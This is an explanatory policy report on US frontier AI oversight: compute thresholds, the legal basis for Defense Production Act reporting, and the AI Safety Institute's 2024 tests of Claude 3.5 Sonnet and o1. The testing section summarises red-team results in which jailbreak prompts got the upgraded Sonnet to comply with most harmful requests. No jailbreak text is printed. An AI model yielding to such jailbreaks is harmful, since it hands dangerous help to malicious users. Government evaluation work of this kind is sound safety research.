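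*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that regulation could itself speed up this trend, because a threshold gives companies another reason to find ways to train with less computing power. Heim and Koessler reply that a company using a given method can't cut its computation without weakening its model. Better methods lower the requirement over time, but companies want those anyway because they save money. This seems right for a duty as light as Biden's, since few companies would redesign a $70 million training run to avoid a questionnaire. A threshold with heavier duties might well change their behaviour.

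Distillation is harder to deal with, because a developer can train a small model on a large one's outputs and get similar abilities for much less computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the ways a capable model could stay below a threshold, along with fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the main run's computation. Biden's order didn't say whether the large model's computation should count towards the small model's total. Hooker warns that gaps like this make a threshold easy to game.

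A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it do more computation each time it answers, for example by reasoning at length or by trying many answers and choosing the best. This computation doesn't count as training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that it could let a model below the threshold match one above it. There are limits, since a model at GPT-4's level might not make good use of 100,000 times its usual computation. Adding this computation to the training total wouldn't work well, because the figure would then depend on how people use the model. The paper tentatively suggests a second, lower threshold alongside 10^26.

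### What GPT-5 changed

The strongest evidence for the critics came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks it probably took less training computation than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. Earlier GPT models had each been about 100 times larger than the one before. If OpenAI had kept that up, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

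Epoch attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the stage after the main run on broad data. Until about 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much computation on the main run as on post-training. New techniques for teaching models to reason then made post-training far more productive. Epoch roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer cut the main run by a factor of ten without losing performance. In its example, a model that cost $20 million for the main run and $2 million for post-training could match one that had cost $200 million and $2 million, respectively.

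Epoch found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its computation, which would put them below about 6 × 10^25 operations. A 10^26 threshold could therefore have missed many of the leading models of that period, possibly including GPT-5. This weakens a common defence of thresholds, that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most computation. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made that argument when GPT-4 was a current model.

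Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run toward the threshold, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the computation. BIS's proposal also counted post-training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its outputs. BIS's approach looks better now that post-training takes a larger share of the computation and has more effect on what a model can do. But it would still have missed a model whose total was below 10^26 operations.

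Epoch expected the dip to be temporary. It argued that developers couldn't keep expanding post-training so quickly for much more than a year, that the total would then start rising again, and that GPT-6 would probably need more computation than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but no one has published an estimate of its training computation, so Epoch's prediction can't be checked.

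### Should the threshold move?

Biden expected the Commerce Department to update the numbers, but it isn't obvious whether they should rise or fall. Better training methods let developers reach a given level of capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it. Chips get cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies, and experience may show that models just above the threshold are fairly harmless. Epoch AI concludes that regulators with a fixed threshold will have to either raise it or deal with a very large number of models.

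Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine computation with other measures in a risk index. This would keep the number of covered models manageable. But developers would find it harder to tell before a training run whether they had to report it, and being able to tell was one of the main attractions of 10^26.

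Capability tests measure danger more directly than computation does, but they require an existing model, so they can't replace a trigger that applies before training. Heim and Koessler suggest using computation to decide which models to examine and capability tests to help decide what safeguards those models need. In June 2026, the Trump administration chose a capability threshold for its own order. The threshold is classified and covers only cyber capabilities.

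## Was the Defense Production Act a lawful basis, and who opposed its use?

No court ruled on whether the Defense Production Act (DPA) allowed Biden to make AI developers report to the government. The text of the act supports his position on most points. Republicans and free-market groups still called the reporting requirement an abuse of power. Most of the technology companies and trade groups that commented on the 2024 proposal asked the government to change the requirement rather than end it.

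### What the act is for

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, during the Korean War, so that industry could supply the military. Some of its original powers were broad, but the president's power to condemn property and the last of the act's controls on credit ended in 1953, according to the official compilation, U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950).

Three of the seven original titles remain. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describe what each allows:

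- Title I lets the president make companies put certain contracts ahead of their other business, and allocate materials, services and facilities.
- Title III pays for new industrial capacity through subsidies, purchases and loans.
- Title VII contains general provisions, including section 705, the power to gather information.

Congress has also widened the act's definition of "national defense" several times, and it now covers energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the act well outside weapons production, for example to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and to get masks and ventilators made during the COVID-19 pandemic.

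Biden's order cited the DPA without saying which section it relied on. Bullock and colleagues inferred that it was section 705, because the order's phrase "information, reports, or records" closely follows that section's wording. BIS confirmed this in its September 2024 proposed rule.

### Section 705 and its penalties

Section 705 of the act is codified at 50 U.S.C. § 4555. It lets the president demand information and reports from any person, make them keep records, inspect their books and premises, and take their sworn testimony. The demand must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the act. In 2003 Congress specified that the power includes gathering information for studies of how well American industry can support the national defence.

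The president must issue regulations allowing an inquiry only after officials have defined its scope and purpose, and only if no federal agency already has adequate data.

If an AI company had refused to answer the January 2024 survey, the government could have subpoenaed it and asked a federal district court to enforce the subpoena. Defying the court's order would have been contempt. Section 706 of the act also lets the government ask for an injunction against anyone who is violating the act or about to.

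Wilfully failing to do what section 705 of the act requires is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine was $1,000 until 1992. The same penalties apply to anyone who wilfully discloses confidential answers, which gives companies some protection against leaks by officials.

A $10,000 fine would hardly matter to a company that can afford a $70 million training run, so the real threats were prison and contempt of court. At a House hearing in March 2024, Representative William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the chief executive or the board would go to prison (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, who supported the order, agreed that enforcement needed more clarification, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposed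 it, said he had no answer either. The statute refers only to "any person". Since the failure has to be wilful, the people most at risk would presumably be those who knowingly decided not to answer.

### How the AI duty differed from an ordinary survey

BIS has mostly used section 705 for industrial base assessments, in which it surveys the companies in an industry once and writes a long report on the industry's condition. It published one on the supply chains for information and communications technology in February 2022, and the Commerce Department had already assessed the AI industry in 1994.

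| | Ordinary survey | AI survey, January 2024 | Proposed AI rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Once | Once | Every quarter |
| Subjects | Typically employment, supply chains, finances and research | Training, weights, red-team results and computing clusters | The same, plus other matters of safety or national security |
| Purpose | A snapshot of an industry | Carrying out Biden's order | Current information for policy decisions |
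| End of the duty | When the company has answered | When the company has answered | After seven quarterly confirmations that nothing has changed |

Some of the AI questions had precedents. In 2018 BIS used section 705 to study the supply chain of the C-17, a military transport aircraft, and Bullock and colleagues note that more than ten pages of its report analyse spending on physical and cyber security. Asking a developer how it protects its weights is fairly similar, but a question about whether its product can copy itself is much further from an ordinary survey.

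The January 2024 survey was the closer of the two to past practice. The standing duty, which never took effect, was more novel.

### Did the act require an emergency?

Many critics treated the DPA as an emergency law. Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the March 2024 hearing, said that the country was not at war and that AI, if it was an emergency at all, was not a temporary one. The new powers therefore had "no logical sunset", she said. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, called the proposed rule an abuse of a Korean War-era power.

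The statute doesn't support this objection. Section 705 does not require a war or emergency, and Bullock and colleagues conclude that the information would at most have to be relevant to the national defence.

The critics' best historical evidence is a remark President George H. W. Bush made after signing a renewal of the DPA in 1992. He said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data on American industry would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in businesses. The remark is not legally binding, and it carries even less weight against the current text because Congress added the sentence on industry studies 11 years later and did not limit it to wartime.

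### Did the reports have anything to do with production?

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told the hearing that the supply of AI for defence was not under threat, because the United States led the world in AI. Even if it were, he said, the order's reporting requirement would not increase production. When Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked what goods the order directed companies to produce, Chilson answered that it was documents full of sensitive commercial information.

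BIS answered in the Federal Register six months later. It said that manufacturers already use AI in aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software, and that the defence industry will need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. BIS argued that the government therefore has to know whether these models are reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill someone. It said the government also has to prepare industry for the possibility that an adversary will use such models to develop weapons.

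Bullock and colleagues add that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as injection molding. They find it hard to imagine a court ruling that a new technology's security flaws are irrelevant to an act meant to promote national security.

That argument works well for most of what BIS wanted to know. Who owns the weights, how large the clusters are and whether a hostile government could tamper with a model all affect whether the military can depend on that model. The argument is less convincing for a test of whether a model helps terrorists make biological weapons. BIS could say that the defence industry must be ready to counter such weapons, but by that reasoning almost any information about a dangerous product would be relevant. Mace made a similar point when she asked whether a president could use the same justification to demand sensitive plans from companies in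 any emerging technology. Chilson replied that the order offered "no limiting principle".

### Could a survey go on indefinitely?

Bullock and colleagues support the legality of the duty, but they call its indefinite duration unusual, since past surveys recorded an industry's condition at a single point in time. They also think that such an aggressive use of section 705 in peacetime raises "potentially troubling issues relating to executive overreach".

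Bullock (2024) was less worried three months later. He wrote in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that nothing in the act says these surveys can't be continuous. The wording of section 705 supports him, because it allows the president to act "by regulation" and to require both reports and record-keeping, which would be odd language for a power that officials could use only once per industry.

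A challenger might have had a stronger case under the statute's two conditions. The draft rule's open-ended questions are hard to reconcile with the requirement to define an inquiry's scope and purpose in advance. BIS could have replied that it would define the scope each time it sent questions. A company could also have argued that the government already had adequate data from the testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, though those agreements covered only two developers. Neither argument featured in the public debate, which was mostly about emergencies and production.

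### Major questions and compelled speech

Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. Several witnesses in March 2024 made the underlying argument, though none named the doctrine. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the order raised separation-of-powers concerns because Congress was still debating how to govern AI. Chilson said the DPA "does not empower the President to skip ahead of Congress".

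The doctrine would have been a serious problem for a licensing scheme. Bullock and colleagues discuss whether a president could build one from Title I, by allocating chips only to companies that met safety conditions, and say this would be "unprecedentedly aggressive". No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. Biden's reporting duty was much smaller, requiring only some paperwork from a few large companies, and Congress had expressly given the president the power to demand reports. A judge who thought AI important enough might still have applied the doctrine, but the case for doing so looks weak.

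Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly distinguishes between the titles, describing Title I as the act's "core compulsion power" and a move from Title VII to Title I as an enormous escalation.

The compelled-speech argument is that the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies say things. The August 2024 decision in *NetChoice v. Bonta* gave critics some support. In that case, brought by a trade group for large technology companies, a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make online businesses write reports on the risk of children seeing harmful content on their services.

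California, however, asked companies to report their opinions about lawful speech, while Biden's order called for the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, which the companies would have given to BIS in confidence. Courts generally let the government collect factual reports from businesses for a legitimate purpose. The argument would have been stronger if BIS had asked how a model handled politics or disinformation, but section 4.2 mentioned neither. Mace asked the witnesses whether developers should have to hand over even their tests on politics and religion, and Thierer worried that officials could use such information to pressure companies informally.

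### Why no court decided

By July 2024, according to Bullock and colleagues, nobody had sued over the reporting requirement. In October, Bullock said a suit was unlikely. It would probably have to come from an AI company that had to report, because states and advocacy groups could complain but the order didn't require them to report anything. None of the leading companies seemed to object to the basic idea, and they had already promised to share similar information voluntarily.

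Bullock thought the objections "were not legally sound", even if critics could reasonably call the policy bad. He quoted James Baker, a former federal judge, who had written that section 705 "is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong". Baker's CSET paper, *A DPA for the 21st Century*, came out in 2021, two years before Biden's order, and described the DPA as one of the most important potential tools for governing AI. Baker also predicted that using section 705 on private AI companies would lead to "challenge and controversy".

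The order's use of the Defense Production Act drew controversy but no legal challenge, and Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 removed the reason to bring one. Bullock had predicted that the reporting requirements were "here to stay" unless a new administration decided to scrap them.

### Republican opposition in 2024

On 2 February 2024, 20 states, all with Republican attorneys general, objected to the order in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The Utah Attorney General, who led the group, said in a press release that the DPA lets a president order the production of materials for military defence but not supervise the development of an emerging technology. The states also warned in the letter, as quoted by Fox News, that NIST should not use its work under the order to push "a partisan agenda of censorship".

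The same two themes came up at the hearing on 21 March. Mace called the use of the DPA "quite frankly, illegal" and cited the attorneys general. She also doubted that the Commerce Department could keep developers' secrets safe, because hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before. Thierer said the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head" by turning a law meant to encourage production into one that would curtail innovation.

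Section 4.2 of Biden's order required only reports, but opponents often described a heavier duty. Mace said that companies would have to share their secrets "on a daily basis", but the order used the word "ongoing". Huddleston said that developers would have to submit to red-teaming run by the government. The Utah press release refers to "mandatory testing", and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, also describes the section as imposing testing requirements.

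At the hearing, Burchett also asked whether anyone had previously used the DPA to extract information from companies. Thierer and Chilson both said they were not aware of any such use, although BIS had done this for years through its industry surveys.

In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. The platform did not mention the DPA. For the party as a whole, the use of the statute was only one of several reasons to repeal the order.

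### What supporters said

Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the senior Democrat at the hearing, defended the order mainly by attacking Congress. He said it had passed 31 laws that term, and half of them named post offices. None of the 28 AI bills Chilson had mentioned had become law. Connolly argued that when one branch fails to act, "that creates a vacuum that almost demands the others act". He also pointed out that witnesses Republicans had chosen for an earlier hearing had praised the order. Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the charge of overreach absurd.

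Turner Lee argued that Biden had used the DPA because Congress had not acted, and that clear requirements would help companies innovate by giving them more certainty.

Biden turned to an old statute, the Defense Production Act, because Congress had not acted, but that inaction doesn't make his use of it lawful. Under Justice Jackson's framework from the steel seizure case, a president's authority is uncertain when Congress is silent. Biden therefore needed section 705 of the Act to cover the reports, and BIS's explanation of their link to defence was a better legal argument than any the Democrats made at the hearing.

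### Who objected to the reports themselves?

In its October 2024 comments on the proposed rule, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation opposed both the use of the DPA and the reporting requirement itself. It asked BIS to withdraw the rule because of its legal basis and because it might stifle innovation and expose companies' proprietary information. Its sister organisation, Americans for Prosperity, repeated the complaint about emergency powers in its *AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), after Trump had revoked the order.

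Business groups objected less strongly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought that BIS had not justified quarterly reports and recommended annual ones. In February its policy director, Michael Richards (2024), had raised "serious process concerns" about the order, while praising NIST's work on AI. CCIA, a technology trade association, was more supportive of the rule. In *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), it said that it appreciated BIS's efforts to make sure that these models operate safely, and asked for reports once or twice a year, with safeguards for the information.

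Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to file these reports, and neither opposed mandatory reporting in principle. Bullock summarises their comments. Anthropic wanted to report twice a year instead of four times, with more time to answer questions, clearer definitions and secure handling of its answers. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it only to keep safe and reliable AI available. OpenAI's request would have limited the open-ended questions in the draft. Accepting the duty was fairly easy for both companies, since they were already sharing information with the government and a rule would have made their competitors report too.

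Some supporters of the rule wanted the government to go further. In *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute called for broader quarterly reports, a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and a registry of large collections of chips. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule but urged Congress to authorise it explicitly. An explicit statute would have answered the main legal objections, and a new president could not have removed it by revoking an order.

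### The act's own expiry date

The DPA is temporary. In 2019 Congress renewed it for six years, until September 2025. By February 2026 Congress had extended it again, but only until 30 September 2026, according to both Lawfare and Courthouse News.

Some opponents of Biden's order saw the renewal of the Defense Production Act (DPA) as a chance to narrow it. In *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, the National Taxpayers Union urged Congress not to renew such broad powers without considering reforms. It quoted Phil Gramm, a former Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, who had called the DPA "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law".

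The debate changed in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, part of a Republican administration, reportedly threatened to invoke the act against Anthropic in a dispute over the safety limits on its models. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog that carried Lawfare's analysis, says that Biden's precedent "cuts both ways" for the company. Developers had accepted in 2024 that the act could apply to AI, which makes it harder to argue that it does not cover their products. But they had only given the government information, whereas Hegseth's threat probably rested on Title I.

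Congress then considered a larger rewrite, which the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes. In June 2026 a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would have limited government control of the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to one year, with a possible extension of up to 180 days. It is not clear whether Congress renewed the DPA before the September 2026 deadline.

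If the act lapsed, the power to demand reports might not end immediately. Section 705 grants this power while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But the U.S. Code notes that another part of the act sets a termination date for the section, so a company could argue that the power had ended with the rest of the act. It would find it harder to escape punishment for refusing to report before the lapse, because section 706 allows prosecution for earlier offences.

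## What did the AI Safety Institute test, and on what terms?

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his order, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The department put AISI inside NIST, its standards agency, and assigned it to evaluate the most advanced models. AISI was preparing to test models only with the developers' permission, while another part of the department was requiring developers to report their own tests.

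AISI had no statute of its own. The U.S. Department of Commerce's founding press release, *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023), refers to the executive order and to NIST's history of developing standards, but cites no act of Congress. As an office within NIST, AISI had no more power than NIST, which doesn't regulate, so it could not demand access to a model, fine a company that refused, or delay a release.

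The institute also had little money. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024) set out a plan to give it up to $10 million in the 2024 fiscal year by moving money from NIST's existing research budget, which had just fallen from $890 million to $857 million. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) warned that if underfunding continued, NIST would have to choose between its employees' safety and its core research. According to NIST's *FY 2025*, the Biden administration requested another $47.7 million for NIST's AI work in 2025, including the institute. Any increase seems not to have lasted, because the Associated Press still put the body's allocation at $10 million a year in 2026. By Heim and Koessler's estimate, a single training run at the 10^26 threshold would have cost seven times that amount.

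Neither budget document gives the staff size. Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as the first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

On 29 August 2024, AISI announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

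According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for AISI to receive access to the company's major new models before and after their public release. AISI and the companies would also jointly research how to evaluate models' capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. AISI planned to work closely with the UK AI Safety Institute to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

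The government has not published the memoranda themselves, so outsiders can't tell which models count as "major", how long before release a company has to provide one, or whether it has to provide a version without safeguards. They also can't tell whether a company could stop AISI from publishing a result, or how either side could end the arrangement.

The agreements still went further than the voluntary commitments of July 2023, which let companies choose their own outside testers. Anthropic and OpenAI had now agreed to work with a particular government body, AISI. It had no legal remedy if they backed out, but within four months it had tested a new model from each company.

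### How the institutes ran their tests

AISI carried out both published evaluations with its British counterpart. The two institutes ran separate tests and helped each other improve their methods and interpret the results. Both models they tested are long out of date, so the scores are mainly useful as a record of how government testing worked in 2024.

The staff first ran the model on a practice set of tasks and checked the results by hand for problems in their setup that made the model look weaker than it was. They then adjusted the prompts and software and ran the full set.

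In many tests, the model acted as an agent, meaning it used software tools to work towards a goal over many steps. At each step, the testers' program sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done. The model proposed an action, and the program carried it out on an isolated virtual computer and added the result to the next prompt. This repeated until the model finished the task or reached a limit, which was 100 messages in AISI's hacking tests.

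To test hacking ability, both institutes used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. They usually gave the model ten attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt worked. This scoring is reasonable because an attacker can also keep trying and will know when an attack has succeeded.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

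US AISI and UK AISI (2024) shared their initial findings on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Anthropic before the company released the model on 22 October 2024, and published their technical report on 19 November. They compared the model with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and tested it in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards.

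In biology, AISI used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks. The upgraded Sonnet did much worse than human experts at planning DNA cloning, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures, and about as well at reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only when AISI gave it software for analysing them. Testing the model without tools, as earlier evaluations had often done, would have missed this.

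None of these questions were about biological weapons. AISI measured general laboratory skills that might help someone misuse biology, and it noted that studies of people doing real laboratory work with a model's help would be better evidence. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings.

AISI tested hacking ability with Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from public competitions. The upgraded Sonnet solved 32.5% of them and the best of the other models solved 35%, a difference smaller than the measurement error. No model solved a challenge that took more than 75 minutes for the first human team to solve.

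The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately so that the answers were less likely to be in the models' training data. Sonnet solved 90% of the challenges at the level of a technical non-expert and 36% at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, someone with one to three years' experience. The UK testers also gave it hints on some challenges it had failed. On one, it still couldn't produce a working attack when given the correct strategy and a partly written program.

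To test AI development skills, AISI had the model improve other machine-learning models. On a scale where 0% is no improvement and 100% is the best human result, Sonnet averaged 57%. The best comparison model scored 48% in the report's summary but 46% in its detailed results. The improvement over the older Sonnet was not statistically significant.

The most worrying results concerned safeguards. Both institutes tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The UK institute reused one it had developed for the older Sonnet, without changing it. This jailbreak got the new model to comply with 78% of a public set of harmful requests on a single try and 98% within five tries. It barely changed the model's accuracy on difficult science questions, so it weakened refusals without reducing the model's abilities much.

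AISI used an AI model to score the answers from 1 (unhelpful) to 5 (exceptionally helpful). Without a jailbreak, 98% scored 1. With each of the four jailbreaks AISI analysed, at least half scored 4 or 5. AISI checked the scoring model against 50 answers that its staff had graded by hand. The two scores matched on 32 answers and were within one point on 47. The scores are reliable enough to show that the safeguards often failed, but not to conclude much from small differences between jailbreaks.

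The UK institute concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious requests. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their evaluation of it that month. They again tested abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, but did not test safeguards. They added the upgraded Sonnet to the models used for comparison.

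| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% or 46% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
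| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The clearest advance was on Cybench, where o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. Experts from CISA and the NSA read transcripts of the models' attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what the models could do in practice. The report does not include their conclusions.

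On the UK hacking challenges, o1 did no better than the upgraded Sonnet. The report's summary gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46%, but the results section gives it as 36%. The upgraded Sonnet's score at that level rose from 36% in the November report to 46% in December. The set had only 13 or 14 challenges, so ten-point differences mean little.

In biology, AISI found that o1 was generally weaker than human experts except at reading tables. But when AISI asked each cloning question 20 times and took the most common answer, o1 matched the experts. AISI did not repeat this on the 600 sequence questions because of the cost. It also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that models had to supply an answer instead of choosing one. Most scores fell, which suggests that some of the models' success on the original questions came from eliminating wrong options. Many of o1's wrong answers were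 very close, though, such as 380 instead of 379.

For the o1 evaluation, OpenAI provided an early version of the model that had trouble using tools and formatting its output, and that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version. The institutes changed their software to help the model recover from errors and reran all the tests, but they warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. Earlier access gives testers more time, but the model they test may differ more from the one the public gets.

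### Guidance for developers' own tests

AISI also tried to improve developers' own testing. On 26 July 2024, the Commerce Department released AI 800-1, the institute's draft guidance on managing misuse risk from dual-use foundation models. NIST said the draft was meant to help developers evaluate and mitigate such risks. It came out on the deadline for NIST's guidelines on red-team tests, 270 days after Biden signed his order.

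Developers did not have to follow AI 800-1, but the order could have given it some indirect legal force, because NIST's red-teaming guidance was to replace the interim list of subjects on which companies had to report test results. It is unclear whether a draft was enough to replace that list. After Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the guidance had no presidential instruction behind it, and following it was entirely voluntary.

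### Could tests on these terms make models safer?

The two institutes' own technical reports are good evidence for the complaint that testers had too little time. Both refer to "a limited period of access" without giving the number of days. The UK institute wrote that time constraints kept it from assessing the upper limit of o1's capabilities. Both institutes expected users to find ways to get more out of the models than the testers had.

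The Effective Altruism Forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred that Anthropic gave the UK institute only very shallow access to test the original June 2024 model. It warned that testers with so little access might miss dangerous capabilities that users would later find. Access seems to have been somewhat better by October, when AISI had a non-public version of the upgraded Sonnet that would answer harmful requests. But AISI reported using that version to grade other answers, so it isn't clear how much it helped in testing the model's own capabilities.

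Critics can also point out that the tests depended on the developers' consent. Fifteen companies made the White House commitments in 2023, but AISI announced testing agreements with only two of them in August 2024. A developer that expected an embarrassing result could refuse to sign, or sign and later withhold a model.

The most serious objection is that the results did not have to affect a release. Both reports include a disclaimer that the findings do not indicate whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". Anthropic received the initial findings before it released Sonnet, but the institutes did not report whether it changed anything in response. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, called the results on biology and safeguards alarming and took them as evidence that AISI's work was important, but AISI could not have required Anthropic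 to fix the safeguards before the release.

Supporters of the voluntary approach can argue that it produced real tests quickly. AISI published its first joint evaluation less than 13 months after the department announced the institute, and less than 12 weeks after signing the agreements. BIS had not finalised its reporting rule by then. The agreements also let government scientists examine unreleased models themselves, which the rule would not have done.

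AISI staff also learned from the work that giving a model tools can change its score on biology tests, that multiple-choice questions can overstate a model's ability, and that testing an unfinished model may require changes to the testing software. They could not have learned all of this by reading companies' reports. In its account of the year, the U.S. Department of Commerce also credited itself with staffing the institute and creating a consortium of about 280 members around it.

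Trust is harder to demonstrate, but there are some signs of it. Anthropic had let the UK institute test the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before AISI had its own agreement, and the British testers shared their results with AISI. Anthropic also provided a non-public version of the upgraded model, which a company would presumably be reluctant to give to a body it saw as an opponent.

But a mandate would not necessarily have been slower. The Commerce Department sent out its compulsory survey within 90 days of Biden's order. Building a capable testing team takes longer, but the government could have hired the same people while requiring companies to cooperate. The prospect of regulation may even have made the companies more willing to cooperate. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the agreements came amid growing pressure for AI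 laws, including a controversial bill in California.

The voluntary approach was probably useful for learning how to test models, but it was probably a poor way to prevent the release of a dangerous one. The 2024 evaluations give little evidence about how a company would have responded to a much more serious finding, because neither model tested was far ahead of those already on the market.

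## What did the consortium around the institute do?

AISI tested models from only two companies, but NIST also brought hundreds of organisations together in the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) to work out how to test AI systems. Its job was to help NIST write guidelines and find better ways of measuring what AI systems do. The consortium had no power to make rules, and there is no public sign that it tested a frontier model.

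NIST announced the plan in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a Federal Register notice published three days after Biden signed his order. Organisations had until 15 January 2024 to send a letter of interest, and NIST received more than 600. Raimondo launched the consortium on 8 February with over 200 members. NIST kept admitting organisations that had met the January deadline, and by December the consortium had more than 290 members, roughly half of the applicants.

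### Who joined, and on what terms?

Only a few members could have trained a frontier model. The first member list (NIST, 2024) includes Amazon, Anthropic and Apple, but also the chip designer AMD, Bank of America, American University's business school and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and some state and local governments also joined.

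To join the consortium, an organisation had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST. Congress created this kind of contract in 1986 so that federal laboratories could do research with outside partners. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it can't pay the partner. NIST could offer a different agreement to organisations that can't legally sign a CRADA.

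NIST expected each member to contribute expertise in at least one listed area, such as AI metrology (the science of measuring AI systems), system design or human-AI teaming. Members could also offer products, data or models, though NIST warned that it might not use them. In return, members could work with NIST's scientists and each other. According to AIwire (2024), one of the consortium's goals was to create a "sharing space" for people with a stake in AI.

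In its descriptions of membership, NIST mentions no duty to let AISI test a model, report test results, follow the resulting guidance or delay a release. Anthropic was in the first group of members, but AISI got access to its major new models through a separate memorandum the two signed six months later. A company could therefore belong to the consortium for years without showing the government anything it hadn't already released.

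### The working groups

Slides from NIST (2024) list five working groups, which were to "sustain, scale, and implement" parts of Biden's order:

- risk management for generative AI;
- synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio and video that AI systems produce;
- capability evaluations;
- red-teaming;
- safety and security.

The groups on capability evaluations and red-teaming were the most relevant to frontier models. Biden had told NIST to start work on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. NIST also had to write the red-teaming guidelines and work with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to make testing environments available.

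It is hard to find out what either group did from month to month. NIST published accounts of a general meeting and a workshop, but neither explains how the five groups divided the work, how often they met or which members took part. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* slightly overstated the problem when it reported in May 2026 that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

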